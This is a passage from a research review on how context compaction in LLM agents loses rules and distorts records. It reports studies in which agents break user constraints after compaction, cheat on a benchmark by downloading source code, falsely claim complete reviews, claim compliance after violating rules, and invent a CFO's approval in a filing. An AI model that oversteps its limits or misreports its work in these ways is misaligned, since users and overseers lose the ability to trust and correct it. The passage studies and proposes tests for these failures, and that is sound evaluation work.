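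The real figures are often close to this. For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt and tool-use histories, compliance was 46.1 percent without the constraint, 58.5 percent after compaction and 98.3 percent with the constraint restated. Effective retention was therefore 23.8 percent.

The formula compares compaction with a fresh reminder, not with leaving the history alone. Compaction looks less harmful in the second comparison. Given the full history with the constraint in its first message, gpt-oss-120b complied in only 65.1 percent of cases, so most of the gap between 58.5 and 98.3 percent was there without compaction. Qwen3 and Gemma-4 answered the same questions, and both complied more often after compaction than with the full history, so models can evidently overlook a rule that is still in a long history.

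The loss was clearer in a more realistic test of six of the constraints, in which gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools instead of choosing between two answers. Among the cases that the judge could classify, the model complied in 73.4 percent with the full history and 31.8 percent after compaction, compared with 27.8 percent when it had never been given a constraint. In one example, the user had told the agent to draft emails but never send them, and after compaction the agent sent one.

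### The model that writes the summary

When an agent breaks a rule after compaction, the fault could lie with the summary or with the model that acts on it. Chen (2026) separated these two causes in *Governance Decay*. Each of the nine test scenarios begins with a policy, continues with harmless tasks and ends with a request that the policy forbids. In one, the policy bars the agent from emailing anyone outside the company, and the user later asks it to do so. A program checks details of the agent's tool call, such as the recipient's address, so the count of violations doesn't depend on a judge model.

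Chen ran the scenarios on seven models, with 27 runs per model in each condition. With the full history, no model broke a policy. After one compaction, violations rose to 30 percent on average, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the history had never contained a policy, the average was 47 percent, so the compacted policies still had some effect. With the full history as the upper bound in the formula above, effective retention in compliance rates is (70 − 53) / (100 − 53), or 36 percent.

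The average combines two groups of policies. Five were ordinary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English. Violations of these rose from 0 to 50 percent. The other four forbade things that models tend to refuse on their own, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 percentage points. An operator who tests compaction only with obviously dangerous requests may therefore miss that the agent has lost company-specific rules.

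To locate the fault, Chen had each of three models continue from its own summaries and from those of the other two. The table shows the percentage of violations over 15 runs per combination, using only the company rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the policy in 7 percent of runs after reading its own summaries and in 53 percent after reading DeepSeek's. Averaged over the table, violation rates ranged from 9 to 60 percent across summarisers and from 29 to 55 percent across acting models, so the summariser had more influence. An operator who follows Docker's advice to use a smaller summariser should repeat the retention test with that model.

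In a further test with GLM, Chen changed only the policy statement. Violations rose to 60 percent when he removed it from a summary and returned to zero when he put it back. In a larger set of runs on five models, the agent never broke the policy in the 90 runs where a judge found it in the summary, but broke it in 38 percent of the 315 runs where it was missing. That set includes runs in which an attacker planted text to make the summariser drop the policy.

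These tests are harsher than ordinary use in some ways. The forbidden request follows soon after compaction, and Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries. When he lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of policies that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent. Deployed agents usually write much longer summaries. But results from one scaffold may not carry over to another. GLM had no violations after compaction in the main test, but with the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, it broke the company rules in 14 of 20 runs.

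The effect of compaction also depended heavily on where the policy appeared. Compaction did not increase violations when the policy was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved. It increased them by 50 points when the same policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

### Rule loss over many compactions

Salle and colleagues tested agents that work for hours and write most of their own history, a case that neither CONPACT nor Chen's scenarios cover. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the open-source scaffold OpenCode on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper, and in PostTrainBench it trains a small language model. In ProgramBench, it receives documentation and a program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the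 same way.

ProgramBench is useful for measuring retention because its first message contains three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program's code or binary into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. OpenCode doesn't keep that message after compaction, so the rules survive only if the summary includes them. Claude Sonnet 5 read each summary on its own and judged which rules it still included, not whether the agent had obeyed them. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without knowing Sonnet's verdicts. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, Sonnet had counted a rule as kept that the researcher considered lost, so the published loss rates may be slightly too low.

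The first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average. By the tenth compaction the number was 1.93, and by the thirtieth it was 2.65. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Gemini is absent because it cheated in most of its ProgramBench runs and rarely compacted. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same however early compaction began, so someone watching only the scores would not have noticed the missing rules.

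Losses accumulate because a missing rule stays missing, and each later compaction can drop more of the rules that remain. If every summary kept 81 percent of the rules that reached it, about 35 percent would remain after five compactions. Chen found a similar build-up in behaviour, with violations rising from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction.

In ProgramBench, the first summary kept 69 percent of the rules, and the tenth summaries still contained about one rule in three. If every compaction had kept 69 percent of the remaining rules, almost nothing would have been left by the tenth. Real loss doesn't follow that simple formula because some models and some runs keep more of their rules than others. The mix of models also affects the average. At the 160,000-token threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted only about 5 times per run, far less often than the GPT models, so the figures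 for late compactions come largely from models that were already losing more. An operator should therefore plot the loss for each model separately and test as many compactions in a row as a real session would have.

### What real users lose

In a benchmark, the user gives all the instructions at the start. To study users who keep giving instructions as the agent works, Salle and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions recorded with Claude Code. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction and used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract the constraints that users had stated and that still applied when the scaffold compacted the history. The next summary kept 81 percent of these 269 constraints.

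Loss rates again varied widely around the average, depending on the type of constraint. Specifications of what to build made up more than a third of the constraints, and summaries lost only 6.2 percent of them. Summaries lost 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. The ban on the billing folder in the invoice session would count as an exclusion.

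Salle and colleagues again point to what an agent can re-read in its files. If the summary omits that a form needs a cancel button, the agent may still find the button in code it has already written. But the agent can't tell from an untouched folder whether the user has declared it off limits.

The numbers are small, since only 39 of the constraints were instructions about how to work. The exact rates also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same summaries, the overall loss rate was 24.5 percent instead of 19 percent. Features still had the lowest loss rate, and the rates for process instructions and exclusions were still well above average.

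### Why 17 percent and 81 percent can both be right

CONPACT's 17 percent and SWE-chat's 81 percent measure different things. CONPACT's constraints had nothing to do with the surrounding work, and the user stated each one once, at the start of a very long history. SWE-chat's constraints came from people who cared about the task and mentioned them wherever they became relevant. Many described features of the product, which none of CONPACT's did. But even SWE-chat's process instructions and exclusions survived about 64 percent of the time, so the kind of instruction explains only part of the gap.

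The summarisers probably account for more of the difference. Most of CONPACT's were open-weight models that wrote several hundred tokens, and two of its methods wrote no summary. The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, which is instructed to list all user messages, according to the unofficial reading of its prompt mentioned earlier. CONPACT's results for the GitHub constraints also suggest that the summarisers matter more, because they lost more than 70 percent of those constraints even though the constraints were real and belonged to the task.

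The judges also applied different standards. CONPACT required the summary to contain the constraint as an instruction, while the SWE-chat judge accepted a summary that clearly implied it. A summary that describes a feature in detail could therefore pass under the SWE-chat standard but fail under CONPACT's.

Neither figure can serve as an estimate for another system. The 81 percent survival rate is also for a single constraint, and the SWE-chat sessions contained about six each. If losses were independent, only about 28 percent of such sessions would keep all six through one compaction.

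### Whether a lost rule leads to a broken one

Many agents in the ProgramBench runs cheated, for example by downloading the original source code. Salle and colleagues write that the cheating began before the first compaction, so they don't blame it on the missing rules. They suggest that the cheating could instead have led to the omissions, since a model that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

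The detailed results support the point about timing for only one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of its 12 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction, compared with 1 of 21 for the two GPT models. Most of those 21 GPT runs broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. This is weak evidence that the omission caused the violation, because the GPT models' summaries dropped most of the rules at almost every compaction, so nearly anything these agents did late in a run came after such a summary.

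A fairer test is to compare how often agents break a missing rule with how often they break one that is still in the summary. Salle and colleagues took the runs with no violations before the first compaction and checked every rule after every compaction. Agents broke a missing rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) and a rule that was still present in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent). The rate was twice as high for missing rules, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations were of the internet rule.

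Results were similar in the SWE-chat sessions. When a constraint became relevant again after compaction, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had lost (29 percent) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19 percent). This difference could also be chance. It was largest for instructions about how to work, where agents violated 4 of 7 lost constraints and 3 of 19 kept ones. Half of the lost constraints never came up again, so their loss had no visible effect.

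In the inbox experiment and in Chen's scenarios, by contrast, removing or restoring a rule clearly changed what the agent did. Those tests made sure the rule would matter, either by giving the agent a task with many emails it could delete or by asking outright for the forbidden action. In everyday work, a lost rule causes harm only if the agent reaches a situation the rule covers and would act differently without it. The invoice agent is almost certain to reach such a situation, because its next step takes it into the billing folder.

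## Checking whether failures and unverified results are recorded correctly

A lost instruction is missing from the summary, but a record of what happened can be included and still be wrong. In the invoice session, the summary includes "tests pass", which refers to only 14 of the 230 tests. The summary should therefore be checked against the raw log for both missing events and unsupported statements.

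### Six ways a record goes wrong

A summary can mislead even when the model has no reason to hide anything, because cutting 100,000 tokens to one or two thousand drops causes and qualifications along with other details. Finding out whether agents also misreport in their own favour requires a different test. The examples below use the invoice session, with some details added.

| Distortion | In the raw log | In the summary |
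|---|---|---|
| Missing failure | The reset script stopped with a permission error and left several tables empty. | "Corrected the rounding step in export.py." |
| Missing cause | The reset failed because the agent's account may not delete tables. | "The database reset failed." |
| Dropped hedge | "The rounding step may also affect credit notes." | "The rounding step also affects credit notes." |
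| Unsaved output recorded as a result | A script printed new totals for 40 invoices and crashed before it saved them. | "Recalculated 40 invoices." |
| Blurred number | 14 of 230 tests ran, and all 14 passed. | "Tests pass." |
| Early mistake repeated as fact | The agent assumed that the export stores totals in euros, then found that it stores them in cents. | "The export stores totals in euros." |

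To find a missing failure or cause, a reviewer has to go through the log and check whether each event appears in the summary. The reviewer can more easily find dropped hedges, unsaved outputs, imprecise numbers and old mistakes by checking each statement in the summary against the log.

### How often summaries omit or distort

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts with its full history. They stopped each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had a model cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued, with no more steps than the original run had needed. It finished 56.7 percent of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5 percent with the best one, Claude Opus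 5.

GPT-5.6 Sol then listed what the agent needed from each history, about 28 items per task, and checked whether the summaries included them. The summaries kept 69.1 percent of the items, left out 25.3 percent and distorted 5.6 percent.

Distortions were much rarer than omissions, but a single one can redirect a whole task. The summary had turned an open hypothesis into a settled conclusion in 57 percent of the failed runs that stopped early and 46 percent of those that used up their steps. These figures don't show how much this error raises the risk of failure, because they exclude successful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the twelve summarisers, and the researchers checked only some of its judgments by hand.

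In one task, the agent had to identify a school with a Latin name, founded in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before compaction, it found Emmanuel College, which fit the merger and the date, but the name is Hebrew and the town didn't match. With its full history, the agent kept searching and found the right school. After compaction, about 83 percent of the runs stopped early with a wrong answer. The two quickest wrong answers came after two steps, from summaries that either had the heading "Answer Identified" or explained away the conflicting clues. All twelve summaries also repeated the agent's assumption that the school was in a gold-rush town, which the question doesn't mention.

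A summariser can also add statements that come from no tool output. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, researchers ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks in simulated apps, using OpenClaw's summary prompt. They traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on an entry in the summary. No tool output supported the entry in 22 of those cases, and in 3 the output contradicted it.

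In one example, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log listed each habit with a yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". The summariser instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line.

The researchers used a second model to remove unsupported entries from summaries. On a separate set of 168 tasks, the share that the agent solved in all three runs then rose from 64.3 to 73.2 percent. The gain was between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points in three other combinations of model and benchmark, so unsupported entries evidently cause some failures.

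Unsupported entries were correct 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 92.2 percent for supported ones, so an entry without a source is not necessarily false. Open to-do items had no source in 67.7 percent of cases, compared with only 3.4 percent for exact identifiers, so a reviewer is most likely to find invented content in the to-do list.

### The killed script

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code carried two unsaved results from one session into another. On July 11, 2026, Claude Code was running a Python script for the paper's author. The script sent queries to an external service and was supposed to save the answers in a file.

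1. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal.
2. A timeout killed the script before it could save them. The script ended with exit code 143. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends. Zero normally means success, and 143 means that the program received a signal to terminate.
3. Claude Code compacted the session, which was running on Claude Opus 4.7. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with values from their results, and gave no sign that the script had ended abnormally.
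4. A new session on Claude Opus 4.6 started from this summary and treated both results as confirmed. The user did too, and so did a separate Claude chat in which the user mentioned them.
5. The user eventually opened the output file. It recorded 11 queries, all of which had failed with HTTP error 400, and no successes.

The model took the values from terminal output rather than inventing them, although the paper's subtitle refers to fabricated results. The model's mistake was to record the values as if the script had also saved them. Databases avoid this mistake by counting a transaction as complete only once it is in permanent storage. Opening the output file before relying on the summary would have revealed the problem.

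The evidence is thin. A single author reports one main case from their own work, with one setup (Claude Code on Windows, two Claude models and a script that called an external service). The paper quotes only a few words of the summary, so readers can't judge its wording. It also doesn't explain how a script that stopped before saving could leave a file with 11 failed queries. The file may have come from another run.

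The author lists three similar failures from the same two days, including a database synchronisation that had silently failed for twenty days, but none clearly involves compaction.

The author calls the failure reproducible but doesn't report how often it recurs. A reader can try to reproduce the failure with a script that prints results as it runs but saves them only at the end. After a timeout kills the script, the reader compacts the session and compares the summary with the output file.

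### How many facts survive

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drugs, each with an exact value such as 47.3 nM. The model compressed the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 and then answered 20 questions from the summary. It answered 8 correctly and replied to the other 12 that it didn't have the information.

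Admitting a gap does less harm than giving a wrong number, but 20 questions are too few to rule out wrong numbers. The 40 percent accuracy is also hard to explain. If the summary kept 40 percent of the facts, it fitted 800 of them into 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact. The value 47.3 alone takes four. In another test in the same paper, four models answered at most 5 percent of questions correctly after 20-fold compression, which is milder than the 37-fold compression here. The summary in the first test therefore probably lost well over 60 percent of the facts.

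Zahn and Chana tested repeated summarising only on a different kind of material, an 88-turn conversation containing 20 project decisions. Many of these were exact details, such as a response-time limit of 73 milliseconds or a maximum of seven retries.

| Compactions | Total compression | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
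| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

The percentages after compaction are averages over five repetitions. The text also became shorter with each round, so the test can't separate the effects of repetition and stronger compression.

When the model had lost a decision, it confidently used a common default, such as three retries instead of seven. But in the drug test, it acknowledged the gap when asked for a particular fact. Asking directly about details may therefore reveal losses that don't show in the agent's ordinary work.

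Neither test included failed commands or error messages, so the results show that exact details are easily lost but don't measure how often failures are. Zahn and Chana also use the results to argue for their own alternative, a database that stores each fact separately.

### The same history can produce different summaries

A summary that correctly lists a failure is only weak evidence that the next summary will. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise the same history ten times each, at several lengths. They measured variation in summary length as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and scored how similar the summaries were in content, where 1 means the same meaning.

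| Model | Length variation at 4,000 tokens | Length variation at 96,000 tokens | Similarity at 4,000 tokens | Similarity at 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 42.9% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.8% | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 84.5% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.4% | 171.6% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

For gpt-oss-120B, a variation of 68.6 percent around an average of 1,500 tokens would mean a standard deviation of about 1,000 tokens. Variation increased unevenly with length. Llama-3.3-70B varied by only 26.4 percent at 64,000 tokens, so ten summaries per length may be too few for a precise estimate.

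The histories consisted of encyclopedia passages and conversations with questions about them, not logs of commands. The similarity score also compares whole summaries, so it can't show whether a particular error message was kept.

As in CONPACT, the summaries grew far less than the histories, from an average of 981 tokens to 3,015 as the input grew from about 2,000 to 98,000. Cim and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore requests for longer summaries, but their figures are less clear. On one benchmark with 96,000-token histories, gpt-oss-120B's summary was 0.79 percent as long as the input with a concise prompt and 4.16 percent with a very detailed one, so asking for more detail is worth trying. Cim and colleagues had more success dividing the history into blocks and summarising each one separately, which produced longer summaries and more correct answers.

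### False statements that persist

An early example of a lasting false statement comes from an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon. The agent became fixated on an item called TEA, which the player has to bring to a guard in the remakes of the game. The agent was playing the original, where the item doesn't exist.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes an agent playing Pokémon and uses the term "context poisoning" for misinformation about the game that gets into many parts of the agent's context, including the goals and the summary. These errors could take a very long time to undo and led to odd strategies, such as deliberately letting all the agent's Pokémon faint. For a second run, the developers told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The model is now old, and the report doesn't give the frequency of these incidents.

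Similar errors still occur. In one CompAct-Bench task, an agent was looking for a literary critic and had read many spam pages that presented the question as a crossword clue. Qwen 3.7 Plus wrongly wrote in its summary that the critic's name had seven letters, but the agent found the answer anyway. After a summary by GLM 5.2, the agent also began with a seven-letter name and used all 49 remaining steps without finding the answer.

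Compaction also helped in the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed two search results that the agent had overlooked and put the likely answer in its summary, marked as unconfirmed. The agent then confirmed it in three steps, compared with 49 in the original run.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, only 20.5 percent of unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3 percent were still there three summaries later, but the summariser kept adding about four new ones per summary. Further compaction can't be relied on to correct a false statement that persists, because the agent can recover evidence the first summary left out only from the raw log or by checking the files again.

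### Whether agents repeat failed attempts

Engineering blogs often claim that agents retry failed actions after compaction. tianpan.co's *Compaction Traps* describes an agent that fails to write a file because it lacks permission. The summary mentions only that the agent has been "working on writing output files", and the agent soon tries the same write again. The post also cites a benchmark in which agents with compacted histories scored about 4 out of 10 instead of 6, partly because they repeated failed operations, but doesn't name the study.

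Compaction could plausibly lead agents to repeat failed attempts, but no primary study appears to have measured how often this happens. In CompAct-Bench, which comes closest, agents repeated work they had already completed in 54.8 percent of the failed runs to which the measure applied. This was 18.2 percentage points more common when the summary lacked an important fact.

Those figures concern completed work. Chen and colleagues also counted summaries that dropped or reopened a question the agent had already settled, which would include a rejected approach. They found this in none of the runs that stopped early and in 3.6 percent of the runs that used all their steps.

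Success rates and step counts offer indirect evidence of whether summaries record failures correctly. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that success rates fell as the context budget shrank, even though the agents could query the simulated apps again for anything they had lost. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), agents took more steps with compaction, which the researchers interpret as attempts to reconstruct missing information. Most compactions added only a little work, and a few caused most of the harm. Neither result distinguishes retrying a failed action from harmlessly rereading a file.

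Agents may also repeat themselves without any loss of history. Breunig, in *Managing Your Context Is the Key to Successful Agents*, quotes Google's observation that the Pokémon agent tended to repeat past actions once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. A fair test would therefore use an agent with its full history as the baseline. The tester would make a command fail for a lasting reason and compare how often the agent retries it in the baseline, with a summary that mentions the failure, and with a summary that doesn't.

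### A short check

An operator who has the raw log and a readable summary can check a compaction in four steps:

1. In the part of the log that the summary replaced, list every non-zero exit code, failed test, tool error and timeout. Add any tests that never ran.
2. Look for each item in the summary. Note whether the failure is there, whether its cause is there, and whether the agent had resolved it before compaction.
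3. Take every number in the summary and every statement that something is done, fixed or passing, and find the output that supports it. If the statement concerns a saved result, open the file. This is quicker if the summary prompt already requires a label on unverified results.
4. Compact the same history several more times and repeat the comparison, because the summaries may differ.

In the invoice session, the list contains the failed reset and the 216 tests that never ran. The summary mentions neither, so its retention rate for these items is zero out of two. A list of only the failed tests would have been empty, because all 14 tests that ran passed.

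Exit codes don't always show whether something failed. The search command grep returns 1 when it finds no match, which is often harmless. When a shell passes test output through a second command, it normally reports only the second command's exit code, so a failed test run can return 0, the code for success. A script can also handle a rejected query and still end normally. The list of failures should therefore include error messages in the output as well as exit codes.

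A summary can reasonably leave out some failures. An agent can usually continue safely without a record of a typing error that it corrected at once, but it may need to know about a half-finished database reset. Operators should therefore report how often summaries retain resolved failures separately from how often they retain unresolved ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task can fail after compaction even when compaction didn't cause the failure. If a summary omits an earlier failure and the task then goes wrong, the operator can test whether the omission was the cause by restarting the agent several times from the same point, with and without the missing failure in the summary, and comparing the results.

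## Testing whether agents misreport their own errors

In the invoice session, the missing database reset and the vague "tests pass" both make the agent's work look better than it was. But two errors can both favor the agent by chance, so an operator who suspects a bias has to compare how the agent records its successes and its failures.

### What counts as self-serving

A summary or report is self-serving if it omits or softens facts that reflect badly on the agent more often than comparable facts that do not. This definition applies whether or not the agent meant to hide anything.

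A high omission rate for errors doesn't show that summaries are biased toward hiding them. If summaries drop 60 percent of an agent's failed commands, they may drop 60 percent of its successful ones too. Summaries also lose facts that the agent needs, as Chen and colleagues found in CompAct-Bench. *Slipstream* (2026), a study of how to validate summaries, describes a summary that dropped the correct candidate from a list of three, after which the agent gave a wrong answer.

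A summariser that omits failures and successes at equal rates may still be biased in the agent's favour. An unresolved failure usually matters more to the next step than a success does, so a summariser that selected facts purely by usefulness would keep failures more often.

### A paired test

A fair test compares events that matter equally to the rest of the task:

1. The tester writes pairs of events that differ only in whether they count against the agent. In one version of the invoice session, the agent's reset script stops halfway and leaves several tables empty. In the other, the script finishes and refills them. The next task uses the database, so the agent needs to know the outcome either way.
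2. The tester puts the two events at the same point in two copies of one history, in about the same number of words. The scaffold compacts both copies with the same model, prompt and settings.
3. A judge who doesn't know the purpose of the test marks each event as kept, softened or missing. "Softened" means that the summary mentions the event but not its cause, its extent or the agent's part in it.
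4. The tester compares the two retention rates, counting softened events separately.

Before the test, someone who will not see the summaries should confirm that the two events in each pair are equally relevant. The judging could follow CompAct-Bench, where the judge did not know which model had written each summary and a program rejected any judgment that quoted words missing from the source.

Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs. The summaries keep both events in 90 pairs, only the favourable one in 50, only the unfavourable one in 20 and neither in 40. They therefore keep 70 percent of favourable events and 55 percent of unfavourable ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. Without bias, the 70 pairs in which only one event survived should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. A smaller gap takes more pairs to detect. If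 the summaries kept only the favourable event in 20 percent of pairs and only the unfavourable one in 10 percent, the tester would need about 230 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10-point gap.

The gap could still mean that the summariser prefers good news of any kind. To find out, the tester repeats the test with histories in which another agent caused the same events. If retention there is 68 percent for favourable events and 55 percent for unfavourable ones, the gap that concerns the agent's own record is small:

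(70 − 55) − (68 − 55) = 2 percentage points

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) applies a similar comparison to blame. People and language-model agents played a game in pairs and then said how much of each outcome was their own doing. Among people, the partner in the safer position claimed a share of 0.469 after a good outcome but accepted only 0.300 after a bad one. Agents in that position gave almost equal shares, 0.434 and 0.430, which shows that this kind of test can find no bias. Agents in the riskier position accepted somewhat less blame than the credit they claimed.

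No published study appears to have run the paired test on compaction summaries. The best evidence on misreporting comes from agents' final reports, where researchers have counted errors in the agent's favour but have not made the matching comparison.

### False claims of complete work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and then checked which ones the agents had opened. The five scenarios included a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. Twelve models completed 20 runs of each scenario, except for three scenarios that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into every model's context window, so a lack of space can't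 explain why an agent left some unread.

A program counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left a required file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each run's final message, saved report and list of unread files, and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap. Of the 774 incomplete runs, 80.4 percent were misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The table shows four of the models.

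| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap disclosed | Gap not mentioned | Complete review claimed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

These four include the lowest rate, 59 percent, and the highest, 96 percent. An operator needs to count both false statements and omissions, because counting only false statements would make Grok-4.6 look best, while counting only omissions would favour Claude Opus 5.

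Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more, 76.8 percent, but their users knew that the review had gaps.

The study can't show whether agents also understate how many files they opened, because the judge labelled every run that had opened all the files as complete. The rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

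### Reports after a broken rule

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, studied what agents report after they break a rule. Each of their 97 scenarios, set in seven fictional organisations, gave an agent a task it could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacked a second signature. Twelve open-weight models worked without a user present. In some runs, the scaffold told them to finish the task and sent them back to work up to six times when they stopped. This pressure raised the violation rate for rules in internal documents from 32.2 to 43.6 percent.

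Code checked whether an agent had broken the rule, so that finding didn't depend on the agent's account. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then read the transcripts of 178 violations and sorted the final reports into five types. The table gives totals for all twelve models and separate results for four of them.

| Type of report | All models, 178 runs | Gemma 4 26B, 20 runs | Muse Glimmer 30B, 19 runs | Qwen 3.8 27B, 10 runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5 runs |
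|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims compliance | 60 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes the action but doesn't call it a violation | 49 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Discloses the violation and justifies it | 43 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Discloses the violation | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaves the violation out | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Agents omitted the violation entirely in only 2 of the 178 reports. In 109, they claimed compliance or described the action as if it were ordinary work. A reviewer who looks only for missing events would therefore overlook most of the misreporting.

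In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off and notified 6,412 email subscribers. In its final report, the agent listed the update as a draft awaiting approval. In another run, Muse Glimmer 30B falsely wrote in a regulatory filing that the chief financial officer had approved it by email, then repeated the claim in its report. A reviewer comparing the report with the filing would not have caught the false claim, because it appeared in both.

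The sample contains only tasks on which the model broke the rule under pressure and followed it otherwise, so the shares don't describe violations in general. Some models contributed very few runs. Lee and colleagues had the judge label 21 runs twice, and it assigned the same report type both times for 18 of them. The judge was therefore fairly consistent, but this doesn't show that a person would agree with its labels.

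### Reports built on invalid evidence

In the third study, human experts read the reports. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 tasks from industrial quality control, a field with strict rules about when an analysis is valid. For example, an agent must show that a measuring instrument is reliable before it draws conclusions from the measurements. The check passes in some versions of a task and fails in others, and the agent should stop or take another route only when it fails.

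Across 13 models, agents took the right route at 92 percent of the matched decisions where the check passed and 19 percent of those where it failed. An agent that runs an invalid analysis can still warn the reader not to trust it, so Peng and colleagues asked certified quality-control experts to read anonymised reports covering 60 decisions by 11 of the agents. The check had failed at 40 of these and passed at 20.

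The sample contained 32 decisions at which the agent had taken a wrong route after a failed check. In 17 of the reports, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, it withheld the invalid result or used a substitute that the experts accepted. Peng and colleagues weighted the sample to match all the decisions that agents had reached with a failed check, and estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports at 47 percent of those decisions, with an interval from 31 to 61 percent. Experts also found overclaiming at 30 percent of the decisions where the check had passed, so ignoring failed checks doesn't explain all of the misreporting.

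Three language models judged the same reports, but they agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with one another about the rate. This is a reason for caution about Unfinished-Bench, which relied on one model to interpret its reports. The judge in the overclaiming study had an easier task because it received the list of unread files.

### Whether summaries have the same problem

An error in a compaction summary misleads the agent as well as the user. An agent that reads "all files reviewed" in its summary will not open the remaining files, and its work will suffer. This is one reason to expect summaries to be more accurate than final reports.

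There are also reasons to expect the same errors in the report and the summary. The same model usually writes both, and habits from training may carry over. Smyth and colleagues explain that training often gives a whole run a single score at the end. If a run scored well after a summary that overstated the progress, training could reinforce the overstatement along with everything else in the run.

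Subagents are a rough parallel to compaction, because one instance of a model writes for another. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to subagents. Requiring delegation increased the number of complete reviews. But 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that stayed incomplete were misleading, depending on the model, and for the Claude models the rate was higher than without delegation. The figures don't separate errors in the subagents' reports from errors that the main agent added.

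The nearest measurement on compaction summaries concerns permissions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open-weight models tasks with an external list of what the agent was allowed to do, and compared their summaries with the list. If agents bent the record to suit themselves, one might expect them to invent permissions more often than restrictions. In 2,138 summaries, the opposite happened:

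| Model | Summaries with an unsupported permission | Summaries with an unsupported restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 1.2% |
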